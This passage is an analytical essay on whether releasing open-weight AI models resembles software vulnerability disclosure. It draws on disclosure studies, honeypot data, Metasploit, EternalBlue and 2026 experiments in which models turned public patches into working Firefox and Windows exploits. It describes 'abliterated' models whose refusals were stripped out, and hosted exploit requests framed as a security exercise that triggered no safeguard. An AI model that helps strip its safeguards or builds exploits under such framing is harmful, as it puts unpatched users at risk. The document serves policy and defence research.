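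Misuse can go unreported even when a provider is able to see it. In 2026, Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek, two Chinese companies that publish open-weight models, had been secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. Engineers working for a Chinese police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek to build a tool that compared people's movements with police records. The activity came to light only because the requests reached another company. Both customers were using a hosted service, so the providers already had the means to see what they did. For the public to learn about misuse, a provider also has to regard it as misuse, investigate it and publish what it finds.

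Investigations that begin with a victim are a better check, because they don't depend on which model the attacker chose. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, drew on break-ins investigated by Google's subsidiary Mandiant as well as on use of Google's Gemini models. Six months earlier, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) had reported that attackers were using new AI-enabled malware in active operations. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Google was seeing state and criminal groups adopt systems in which several AI agents work together. A count of AI-assisted break-ins by type of model would reveal more than any provider's tally of bans, though investigators would have to identify the model from whatever the attacker left behind.

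Premise 2 holds fairly well for hosted models whose providers look for misuse and publish the results. For private copies, it holds only when the harm is conspicuous or the attacker leaves traces of the model in something defenders can examine. The small number of recorded open-weight attacks is therefore only weak evidence that such attacks are rare.

### Models with safeguards removed

There is plainly some demand for models that will not refuse. Casper (2025), an AI safety researcher at MIT, reported in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published on 30 November 2025, that searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated" turned up some 7,000 models that people had explicitly modified to lack safeguards. Abliteration suppresses refusals by altering a model's weights.

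The figure is a count of published models, not of users or crimes. Several entries may be versions of the same original model, and a search for two words misses models that were described differently or never uploaded. People also have lawful reasons for wanting a model that does not refuse requests, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own company's security.

Download figures would not show how much harm a model causes either. A curious person who tries a model once and a criminal gang that uses it every day for a year may each count as one download, and copies passed between private machines do not add to the total. If a small minority of actors cause nearly all the damage, as EleutherAI guessed, downloads could double without much change in harm, or stay the same while harm rose sharply.

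The 7,000 models show that people commonly remove safeguards and do so openly. That is a useful warning about what published models make possible, and anyone could have obtained it without waiting for someone to be harmed. But it gives defenders almost no indication of which attacks to prepare for.

### Finding dangers without waiting for abuse

EleutherAI argues that open weights let outside researchers study a model themselves, which they can do without observing how criminals use it. The UK AI Security Institute lists widespread red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm, among the benefits of open weights. Casper describes the risks of open weights but considers the safety research they allow enormously valuable.

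Researchers with access to a model's weights can retrain it on harmful material, as a determined criminal might, and measure how dangerous it becomes. Testers who can only send prompts see how the model behaves with its existing training, so they may underestimate how dangerous someone else could make it.

Some useful tests don't require open weights. De Gregorio cites an evaluation in which DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, correctly answered more than 90% of the questions on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to hacking. The result alerted people to a possible danger without an attack taking place, but testers could have put the same questions to a hosted model. A high score also shows only that a model has relevant knowledge, not that it can break into a real network.

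Timing is a bigger weakness, because researchers who discover a serious danger after a model's release can help others prepare but can't prevent the release. The UK AI Security Institute recommends full-access audits, including tests of a deliberately retrained model, before developers decide whether to release it.

Such audits depend on the cooperation of the developer, which chooses who gets access and may keep the results to itself. Casper and his colleagues found that developers of popular recent open-weight models reported little consistent or detailed information about their safety work. Where a developer tests its models poorly or publishes little, open weights let others check its work without permission, though they give criminals the same freedom to experiment.

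## What studies of software vulnerability disclosure found

Software security researchers have argued over a similar choice for decades. Someone who finds a vulnerability in a widely used program can publish it, which alerts the program's maker, its users and criminals at the same time. If the finder keeps quiet, the maker may never repair the flaw, and a criminal may find it independently.

Economists and computer scientists have collected a good deal of data on this older dispute by counting flaws, fixes and attacks. Their results bear mainly on premise 4 of the case for early exposure, that seeing a danger prompts people to act, and premise 5, that the defence arrives in time.

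### From full disclosure to deadlines

Full disclosure means publishing a vulnerability at once, whether or not a fix exists. Around 2000, many researchers did this on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, and some included an exploit, a working method of using the flaw. Supporters argued that only publicity made software vendors release fixes promptly. Opponents replied that full disclosure left users defenceless against attackers who read the post.

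Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately, then publishes after the vendor has released a fix or a deadline has passed. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passed reports to vendors and then published advisories with links to any fixes. In 2000 it adopted a general rule of publishing after 45 days, even if the vendor had no fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that has searched for flaws in other companies' software since 2014, made 90 days the best-known deadline. In 2021 it began withholding technical details for a further 30 days when a vendor met the deadline, to give users time to install the fix.

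A disclosure deadline keeps the threat of publicity but gives the vendor a head start on attackers. Whether that is better than silence or immediate publication depends on several quantities that researchers have tried to measure.

### Does finding flaws use them up?

People who search for vulnerabilities usually assume that a program contains a limited number of them, so each one a well-meaning researcher reports leaves fewer for criminals. Rescorla tested this assumption in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, a 2004 workshop paper, and found little support for it.

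Rescorla compared the cost of break-ins under two choices. If a researcher discloses a flaw and the vendor releases a fix the same day, attackers learn about the flaw and break into machines whose owners have not yet installed the fix. Call that cost *C*pub. If the researcher stays silent, no harm follows unless a criminal finds the same flaw, which happens with probability *p*. The criminal then exploits it in private, at a cost of *C*priv, until somebody notices. The flaw then becomes public anyway, which adds *C*pub. Disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

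*p* × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

For example, if private exploitation does a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, disclosure is worthwhile only when the chance of rediscovery is above 80%.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked at how the rate of discovery changes as a program ages. If researchers are using up the flaws in a release, they should find fewer each year, and someone else would probably have found any given flaw before long. If the rate stays flat, the supply of flaws is effectively unlimited and *p* is close to zero.

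Rescorla used data from ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. He examined one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, with between 39 and 111 flaws per release, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery for any of them. When he pooled 1,391 flaws, in a way that was likely to exaggerate any decline, he got a half-life of about two and a half years.

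Even on that generous estimate, disclosure was not clearly worthwhile, because people generally prefer a loss several years from now to the same loss today. If society discounts future losses by 3% a year, disclosure is worthwhile only when discovery by a criminal causes at least 12% more total loss than discovery by a researcher. At a discount rate of 12%, the figure is 52%. Rescorla thought such differences unlikely, because criminals who use a secret flaw widely tend to reveal it. He concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into searching for flaws, but he did not claim to have shown that searching is useless.

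The study did not measure how hard people were looking for flaws, and ICAT often failed to record which old versions a flaw affected. Readers raised other objections in a mailing list thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?* Thor Lancelot Simon wrote that long experience suggested people do tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla (2004) replied that this was an open question. Another message pointed out that a criminal who alone knew of a flaw could release a worm, a program that spreads by itself, so private exploitation might do far more damage than Rescorla had assumed.

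In 2006, Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* with better data on a single system. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusual priority, and searched its source code history to find when each flaw had entered the program. Over seven and a half years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of which had been present from the start of the study. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, they estimated that people had found about two-thirds of the old flaws by the end.

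In OpenBSD, at least, the number of old flaws seems to have fallen as people found them, though slowly. Half of the old flaws eventually reported had lasted at least 2.6 years. Developers also kept adding new flaws, which account for the other 53 vulnerabilities in the study. Ozment and Schechter had no measure of search effort either, so part of the decline may be due to fewer people looking. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had earlier estimated a faster decline from a smaller data set.

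Later work also found a decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD records to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both programs became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. Finding and fixing flaws probably makes well-maintained software safer, but over years rather than weeks.

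### Does disclosure speed up fixes?

Rescorla wrote in 2004 that there was no good evidence that embarrassment makes vendors improve their products. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues provided some evidence that publicity at least makes vendors release fixes, or patches, sooner. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a security information service, and compared how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public.

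Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. A journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, followed in 2010.

The main difficulty is that researchers do not choose at random when to publish. If they publish once they hear that a patch is nearly ready, disclosure will seem to speed up patches that were coming anyway, but if they publish out of frustration with the slowest vendors, the true effect is larger than the estimate. The study also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, perhaps because CERT/CC had better contacts or supplied useful analysis. A vendor's response may therefore depend on who tells it about the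 flaw as well as on whether the flaw is made public.

This is some of the best evidence for premise 4 in any field close to AI. But getting a patch 29 days sooner does not necessarily make users safer, because after immediate disclosure attackers know about the flaw the whole time the vendor is working on the patch. They may not learn of a privately reported flaw until the patch comes out.

### Does disclosure increase attacks?

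A honeypot is a computer that researchers connect to the internet only to attract attackers. It has no legitimate users, so they can count attacks without separating them from ordinary traffic. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used recordings from 14 honeypots, made over nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They chose 328 vulnerabilities at random from the ICAT database and counted attempts to exploit each one. Some of the vulnerabilities were still secret when the recordings were made, so the researchers could look back for attacks that nobody would have recognised at the time.

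In a simple comparison over time, publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on each machine, and releasing a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks by 0.48 a day. When vendors patched a flaw that had been secret, attacks rose by 0.25 a day, although that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The patches themselves seem to have helped attackers. The first attack came an average of 16 days after a flaw was published with a patch, compared with 40 days when there was no patch to study.

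These results are fragile. Only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted any attacks. In one statistical model, flaws with patches drew the most attacks, but in another that accounted for how long each flaw had been public, unpatched public flaws drew the most. One fitted curve predicts about 35 attacks a day on a published flaw a year after disclosure, while the raw average for published flaws without patches was 0.45. The study is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. It also counted attempts rather than damage, and honeypots miss attackers who target a particular organisation.

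In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham later compared attacks on flaws that researchers had fully disclosed with attacks on flaws disclosed through more limited channels. They found that full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the potential targets. According to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks did not change. Attackers shifted their activity earlier in the life of a flaw and were more active while it lasted.

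That pattern partly resembles what supporters of early exposure predict, since abuse comes sooner without increasing in total. But earlier attacks also come when fewer machines have the fix, which may explain why full disclosure let attackers reach more targets. Early abuse reduces later harm only if defenders respond faster than attackers exploit the vulnerability.

A study covered in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* found that in about nine of 15 months, attackers exploited vulnerabilities at a higher rate than defenders patched them. Which side had the advantage depended on when exploit code appeared. Some companies could not or did not install a patch before they were attacked.

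Keeping a flaw secret does not guarantee safety either. In 2012, Bilge and Dumitraş searched records from computers running Symantec's security software for attacks that had gone unnoticed at the time. They found that attackers had sometimes used a flaw for months before anyone disclosed it, and that attacks increased enormously after disclosure. Both supporters and opponents of disclosure can therefore cite the study.

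### How often do two people find the same flaw?

Keeping a flaw secret is fairly safe if criminals rarely rediscover the flaws that researchers find, and disclosure then mostly informs attackers. If criminals often rediscover them, each week of secrecy carries a risk that they will find the flaw and use it.

Two studies from 2017 differed on how often people independently discover the same software flaw. RAND, a research institute, studied a private collection of exploits for flaws that vendors mostly did not know about, and found that outsiders seldom discovered the same flaws within a year. Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate discoveries in records of browser and phone vulnerabilities and estimated a considerably higher rate.

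The difference probably comes from how the samples differ. People who build exploits for private use have reason to prefer obscure flaws that will stay useful, while many researchers examine popular browsers at the same time with similar tools. Neither rate is likely to hold for software in general.

The risk of rediscovery also depends on how long a flaw is kept secret. If the chance that somebody rediscovers it is 5% each year, the chance over ten years is about 40%. A government that wants to keep a flaw secret for a decade therefore has to take rediscovery into account, even though a researcher deciding whether to wait another month can reasonably ignore it.

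### How long should the finder wait?

In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) used a formal model and concluded that neither permanent secrecy nor instant disclosure is best for society. Vendors do not bear all of their customers' losses, so without pressure they may take too long to release a patch. A disclosure deadline can push them to work faster, but if it is too short, the flaw becomes public before the patch is ready.

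To illustrate the trade-off with an invented example, suppose a vendor takes 40 days to write a patch if it expects publication and 200 days if it does not. A criminal who finds the flaw in secret does 10 units of harm a day, while attackers together do 100 a day once the flaw is public but unpatched. The example leaves out harm after the patch comes out.

If a criminal has a constant chance λ of finding the flaw on any given day, the expected number of days of secret exploitation during a wait of *T* days is

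*T* − (1 − e^(−λ*T*)) / λ.

The table gives the total expected harm for two values of λ.

| Policy | Patch ready | Harm if rediscovery is 0.1% a day | Harm if rediscovery is 2% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Publish after 20 days | Day 40 | about 2,000 | about 2,035 |
| Publish after 40 days | Day 40 | about 8 | about 125 |
| No deadline | Day 200 | about 187 | about 1,509 |

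With these numbers, the best deadline is the shortest one that the vendor can meet. Publishing 20 days too early does far more harm than waiting, even when rediscovery is likely. But the harm from having no deadline rises about eightfold when rediscovery becomes twenty times as likely, so vendors' speed matters more when attackers find flaws faster.

Commey (2026) observes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that a defender-first window for an AI model has the same structure. Selected defenders take the vendor's place, and the danger is that adversaries obtain a comparable model before those defenders have deployed their protection.

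### How AI has changed the patch gap

All the disclosure studies above predate AI models that could write exploits. They also mostly treat the release of a patch as the moment when defenders gain the advantage. But attackers can compare the patched version with the old one, work out the flaw and attack anyone who has not updated.

The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and reaching users. In open-source software, it can begin before the official update, because anyone can read a fix as soon as developers add it to the public code.

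For years, attackers needed scarce expertise to take advantage of this gap, which gave defenders some time. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a report from Anthropic, gives several examples. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a serious flaw from 2023, took about two weeks to appear. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 vulnerabilities took attackers a month or more to exploit.

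The Anthropic researchers tested whether AI models could do this work faster. They gave models 18 security patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages. After a fix appeared in Firefox's public code, users had waited a median of 19 days for the update containing it. Claude Mythos Preview, working on its own, built working exploits for eight of the 18. It also produced eight complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, even though Microsoft does not publish the source code. When the researchers turned off the safeguards on Anthropic's public models, those models could also build some exploits, but fewer than Mythos Preview.

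Firefox was a fairly favourable case for defenders, because it downloads updates automatically and users only have to restart the browser. Companies often take many weeks or months to fix flaws in their business software. On the other hand, the researchers tested Firefox's JavaScript engine without the full browser's other protections. An attacker also has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

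In June, the best results required a model that Anthropic had not released to the public, but by October a model that anyone could download could attack the full browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that the research group Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3, Z.ai's open-weight model, against the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Using only information that was public when each version came out, the model compromised all six. An attacker could have stolen files from a user's computer just by getting the user to visit a malicious web page.

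Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed the model up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. These figures exclude preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early trials and building a realistic test environment, so a newcomer's first attack would cost far more than later ones.

The researchers also spent about $100,000 using the model against Google's Chrome browser, but it failed. They do not treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. The result does show that competing products can differ greatly in how well they resist the same attacker.

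The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox used a separate, unpublished flaw as well as published fixes. Ament and her colleagues reported the flaw to Mozilla, Firefox's developer, which fixed it in the release of 27 October. That should make similar attacks harder, so the six successes do not show that another attack would be as easy.

The experiments also bear on who can see misuse. The researchers used GLM-5.3 through hosting companies, including Z.ai itself, and none of their requests was refused or triggered a safeguard. They had described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as real attackers would. The hosting companies' logs might have helped an investigator afterwards, but they gave Mozilla no warning.

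Neither experiment measured real attacks, and Ament and her colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. Still, the exploits took far less time to build than attacks took to appear in the older studies. The first attack on a newly patched flaw reached the honeypots after an average of 16 days, whereas GLM-5.3 needed at most two days to build an exploit. The Firefox fixes in the Anthropic study took a median of 19 days to reach a release.

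### Disclosure when attackers are fast

In Rescorla's formula, faster exploits raise *C*pub, because attackers reach more machines before their owners install the fix. This makes disclosure less attractive. In the earlier example, private exploitation did a quarter as much damage as public exploitation, so disclosure was worthwhile only if the chance of rediscovery was above 80%. If *C*pub doubles and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to about 89%. If automatic updates halve *C*pub, the threshold falls to about 67%. Rescorla anticipated both effects in 2004 and recommended faster patching.

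AI may also raise *p*, the chance of rediscovery, which favours disclosure. People who use similar models to search the same program may well find the same flaws. In 2026, OpenAI's Codex Security tool independently identified problems matching four of six vulnerabilities that developers later fixed in dnsmasq, a widely used networking program. One case cannot establish a general rate. But if criminals can soon find whatever researchers find, keeping a flaw secret protects users for less time than it used to.

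AI models that make searching easier could also find the remaining old flaws faster than people did in OpenBSD, where it took years. Defenders would benefit from this only if they fix flaws as fast as models find them, because finding flaws without fixing them does not make software safer. Each published fix also gives attackers a clue to the flaw, which they can use against anyone who has not installed the fix.

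Telling the people who can repair a flaw, and giving them a deadline, usually does more good than telling everyone. The patching study suggests that publicity speeds up repairs, but the attack studies suggest that it also speeds up attacks. Coordinated disclosure keeps much of the speed-up in repairs while avoiding some of the speed-up in attacks.

The studies give no reason to wait for criminals to reveal a flaw. In Rescorla's model, discovery by a criminal does more harm than discovery by a researcher, because the criminal exploits the flaw before anyone else knows about it. The model calls this extra harm *C*priv. Real attacks can still reveal flaws that researchers have missed, and administrators may install fixes more diligently when they know that attackers are using a flaw. But these benefits come only after an attack, and software researchers can often get the same warning without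 one.

Disclosure has worked as well as it has in software partly because flaws are unusually easy to repair. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) point out in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that vendors can often write a patch within weeks, that the patch fully removes the flaw, and that vendors can send it to users automatically over the internet. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw on their own, so they learn less from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that these conditions make a reasonable case for public disclosure, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

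The Firefox experiments show that a fix can reach users too late even when it is easy to make. Mozilla had already written the fixes that GLM-5.3 used to attack Firefox users. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but Ament and her colleagues warn that this may not be fast enough. They advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship them. Rescorla thought open-source projects generally could not do this, because their developers share code as they write it. Closed-source vendors can hide a fix until its release, but the Windows results show that a capable model can then build an exploit from the released update. Users are protected only if they install the update before an attacker has done so.

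## How far the software comparison applies to AI models

The disclosure studies would settle much of the argument about open weights if publishing a model were like publishing a software flaw. People in AI have often assumed that it is. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, it called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the decision also drew on that field. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 and published their version, and one of them pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. A University of Washington team published Grover, a model that generates fake news, arguing that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat.

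Shevlane and Dafoe examined whether such arguments still work outside software security.

### Five factors

Their framework compares how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people trying to prevent it. It leaves out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and economic growth. The balance depends on five factors:

1. whether each side would have obtained the knowledge anyway
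2. whether each side can understand and use it
3. how many more people will look for a fix once it is public
4. whether an effective fix exists
5. how easily the fix spreads to everyone who needs it.

The first two factors together show that a publication mainly helps attackers of intermediate skill, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. Very skilled attackers could have worked out the same information themselves, and unskilled ones can't use what they read. Ready-made tools widen the zone to include people with little skill. Published weights are especially useful to people who could not have afforded to train a model.

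| Factor | A software flaw | A published model |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get it anyway? | Often, because flaws are fairly easy to find | Few could train one, but many could use a rival's model |
| Can each side use it? | Attackers must build an exploit; the vendor knows its own code | Both can, if they have or rent the hardware |
| Who looks for a fix? | The vendor and outside researchers, all working on one flaw | Many people, spread across everything the model could help attack |
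| Is there a fix? | Usually a patch that removes the flaw | Often for software, rarely for people's trust in a familiar voice |
| How does the fix spread? | Through updates, many of them automatic | By a different route for each target; private copies of the model stay as they are |

The last three rows favour defenders more clearly for a software flaw than for a model. The first row is harder to judge, because it depends on whether a developer should count other developers' releases. Shevlane and Dafoe think it should not, and advise researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. A strict marginal-risk test does count them, because it treats a rival's published model as part of the baseline. If five companies publish similar models, each can point to the other four and report little marginal risk, although together they have added a lot. But a single company can't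 make its rivals hold back, so the marginal figure may still be accurate for its own decision.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also covers the main benefit that supporters of early exposure expect, which is "sounding the alarm". They count this as a gain for defenders only if the defenders did not already know about the problem. An alarm is therefore valuable when a technology can do harm in many hidden ways, but redundant when there is one obvious way to misuse it.

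### Two tentative conclusions and the replies to them

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and that this would happen more often than in computer security. They were writing about AI research in general, including papers and code, when GPT-2 was a recent model.

In 2023, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* applied the same factors to the weights of much stronger models. Seger and her co-authors accepted that open release had done more good than harm until then. For some models they expected in the near future, they thought the balance would favour attackers more than it does for open-source software. They called this conclusion tentative because the balance varies with the model and its use. They also thought that a model too risky to publish at first might become safe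 to publish later, as society's defences improved.

The main replies concern the standard of proof. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against their own framework and found six incomplete, including the cybersecurity argument by Seger and colleagues. They said the argument had not shown that open models add to the existing risk, though they did not call it wrong. Their own preliminary analysis, from February 2024, found the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and there was no evidence known to them that malicious users had succeeded in automating the work with open models. They also assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not change the balance dramatically. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox make the second assumption much harder to rely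 on.

Others have argued that governments should not act on such uncertain forecasts. The Biden administration's main report on open models advised against restricting weights, according to *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The report found that current capabilities were too poor a guide to judge whether the added risks outweighed the benefits. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that restrictions should meet a minimum standard of evidence. It cites the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which found it unclear how AI would eventually affect the balance between attackers and defenders.

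These are reasonable objections to a ban. But they do not show that a published model resembles a disclosed software flaw, so they give no reason to expect open release to bring the benefits found in the disclosure studies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites early polling from 2025 that suggests a growing consensus among experts that AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity, at least in the short term.

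### Who can repair the weakness?

A browser's developer can repair a flaw in it, but much of the harm people do with AI involves no faulty product. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and deeply ingrained, and which no one is responsible for maintaining.

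Warning the public is a poor substitute for a patch, because people who learn to distrust what they hear and read may also stop believing true things. Software that detects AI-generated material has problems too. When the Grover team filtered out the articles its detector could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices might have to monitor everyone's calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine ones.

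A flaw can also be expensive to repair even when someone is responsible for repairing it. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Each building had someone in charge of its locks, but the only complete remedy was for each building to give up its master-key system. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Both sides were following the customs of their own trade, and a published weakness in locks might go unfixed for decades.

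The developer of a published model can repair the model itself, for example by training a new version to refuse more reliably. An update to ordinary software protects the people who install it, so most have some reason to do so. An update to a published model works only if would-be attackers install it, and Seger and her co-authors point out that attackers have every reason not to.

Defence is still possible. Shevlane and Dafoe expected some technical, institutional or behavioural measure to counter AI misuse in many cases. For example, a bank can delay suspicious transfers even if people cannot trust the voices they hear. But somebody has to design each measure separately, and it usually reduces the harm without ending it.

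### Metasploit

A software flaw report describes one weakness in one program, whereas a model can help with many kinds of attack on many programs. A model is more like the multipurpose attack tools that security researchers have long published.

Metasploit, first released in 2003, is a free collection of working exploits with a common set of controls. Security staff use it to test whether they can break into their own systems. It also lets people attack with exploits they could not have written, so many expected its criminal users to be attackers with little skill, known as "script kiddies".

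Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, tested that expectation with four years of records from about 50 groups of honeypots in 30 countries. They made about 4,000 traffic recordings by running Metasploit's exploits against a copy of the honeypots in a laboratory, then searched the real records for similar traffic. About 19,000 groups of attacks matched, but many were probably unrelated to Metasploit, so the researchers kept only the 700 or so whose activity rose sharply around the date the corresponding exploit came out.

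Attacks in these groups peaked the day after release and had largely stopped a day or two later. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier had expected attacks to rise and fall slowly over days or weeks, as unskilled users gradually heard about a new exploit. They concluded that organised attackers were watching for new releases and trying each one across the internet at once, probably from networks of hijacked computers. Attackers had used some of the exploits shortly before the official release.

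The filter accounts for part of this pattern. It discarded any group of attacks that peaked more than five days from a release, so it would have removed most of the slow spread among unskilled users that the researchers were looking for. A looser filter, which required only that a group first appear within two days of a release, added 80 groups with a similar burst. Only a few hundred machines were attacking on the busiest days. The study is good evidence that some attackers start using a published tool within a day, but weak evidence that unskilled attackers don't use it later.

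A quick burst of attacks helps with early exposure because defenders with honeypots could see it almost immediately, but they would have had very little time to use what they saw. The study also counted only attacks, so it can't show how many break-ins Metasploit prevented by letting security staff find their own weak points first.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, a sophisticated exploit for Microsoft Windows, and a hacking group called the Shadow Brokers leaked it in April 2017. Defenders were unusually well placed because Microsoft had already released a patch. According to the security company Tripwire, every supported version of Windows had a patch available two months before the first major attack.

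That attack, WannaCry, began on 12 May and reached more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, examined its effect on the English health service in *Investigation* (2017). NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. The attack still disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services, and infected 595 general practices. Officials estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. Five hospitals had to divert emergency patients. The damage would have been worse if a researcher had not found and activated a "kill switch" in the malware on the first evening.

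Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, but nobody had installed the patch, so old equipment was not the main reason for the infections. The health department had no formal way of checking whether local organisations followed its advice. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and none had passed, but it could not force them to improve.

NotPetya followed six weeks later. Russian military intelligence aimed it at Ukraine and first spread it through Ukrainian tax software. It used EternalBlue to move between networks, and soon reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian offices. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) identifies eight large listed companies that NotPetya hit directly. Those companies reported costs totalling about $1.8 billion, including $670 million at the drug maker Merck and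 $300 million at the shipping company Maersk, which had to reinstall 45,000 computers. By a conservative estimate, their customers lost a further $7.3 billion because the companies could not supply them.

WannaCry was the kind of warning that supporters of early exposure hope for. It was visible worldwide, and within two days security writers were explaining which flaw it used and that a free fix existed. Even so, the six weeks that followed were not long enough to prevent NotPetya. The case is an imperfect test of early warning because NotPetya could also infect patched computers. After entering a network through one unpatched machine, it collected passwords and used them to log in to others, so a company could install the patch almost everywhere and still lose most of its computers. But Crosignani and colleagues note that many firms had also put off updates for fear of disrupting their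 software.

Warnings of this kind had failed before. Naked Security's *WannaCry benefits from unlearned lessons of Slammer, Conficker* (2017) recalled two earlier worms that also spread through software flaws that Microsoft had already patched. WannaCry seems to have changed habits only partly. ITPro's *Why we’re ignoring the real lesson of WannaCry* cites an anniversary survey by Tanium, which sells patch-management software, in which two-thirds of organisations had not improved how they manage patches.

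These attacks are famous because they did so much damage, so they can't show what usually happens when an exploit becomes public. But they show that large losses are possible even when the fix comes first. EternalBlue was in one respect easier to defend against than a capable published model would be. It exploited a known weakness that had a patch, while a model can also search for flaws that nobody has reported.

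### Defenders can run the model too

The best reply to all this is that, although a model is a general tool, in cybersecurity it still has to work through particular flaws. System owners can use AI to find and repair those flaws first, as Saxe recommends, and they have advantages over attackers, such as access to private source code and to records of how their systems behave. Defenders have no comparable option against voice fraud, since a bank that runs the fraudsters' voice model on its own customers does not make them harder to deceive.

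Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, made it possible to test this reply. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 participating organisations with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The participants' disclosures of vulnerabilities more than doubled relative to those of the Chinese firms. Of the flaws its own staff found, each participant published about four a month before it had the model and about 32 a month afterwards. The time participants took to fix flaws reported by outsiders did not change.

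Mosk found no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, although the older studies suggest they could have. The number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months did not change relative to the number at large firms outside China, but the data can rule out only a big increase, such as a doubling. The number of flaws already under attack when they were disclosed did not fall either, so there is no proof yet that the companies found flaws before attackers who would otherwise have used them to break in. Participants had found far more flaws than they had disclosed, which suggests that repairs may become the bottleneck.

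This evidence supports giving defenders a strong model, but it comes from restricted access, where attackers did not have Mythos Preview. Published weights reach both sides on the same day, and Mosk expects the outcome to depend on the two sides' relative capabilities once attackers have comparable models. He found that public exploit code for the participants' flaws increased by about two-thirds, roughly in line with disclosures, while recorded attacks stayed level. He takes this as a sign that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most rewarding targets. A model that does much of their work could increase that capacity.

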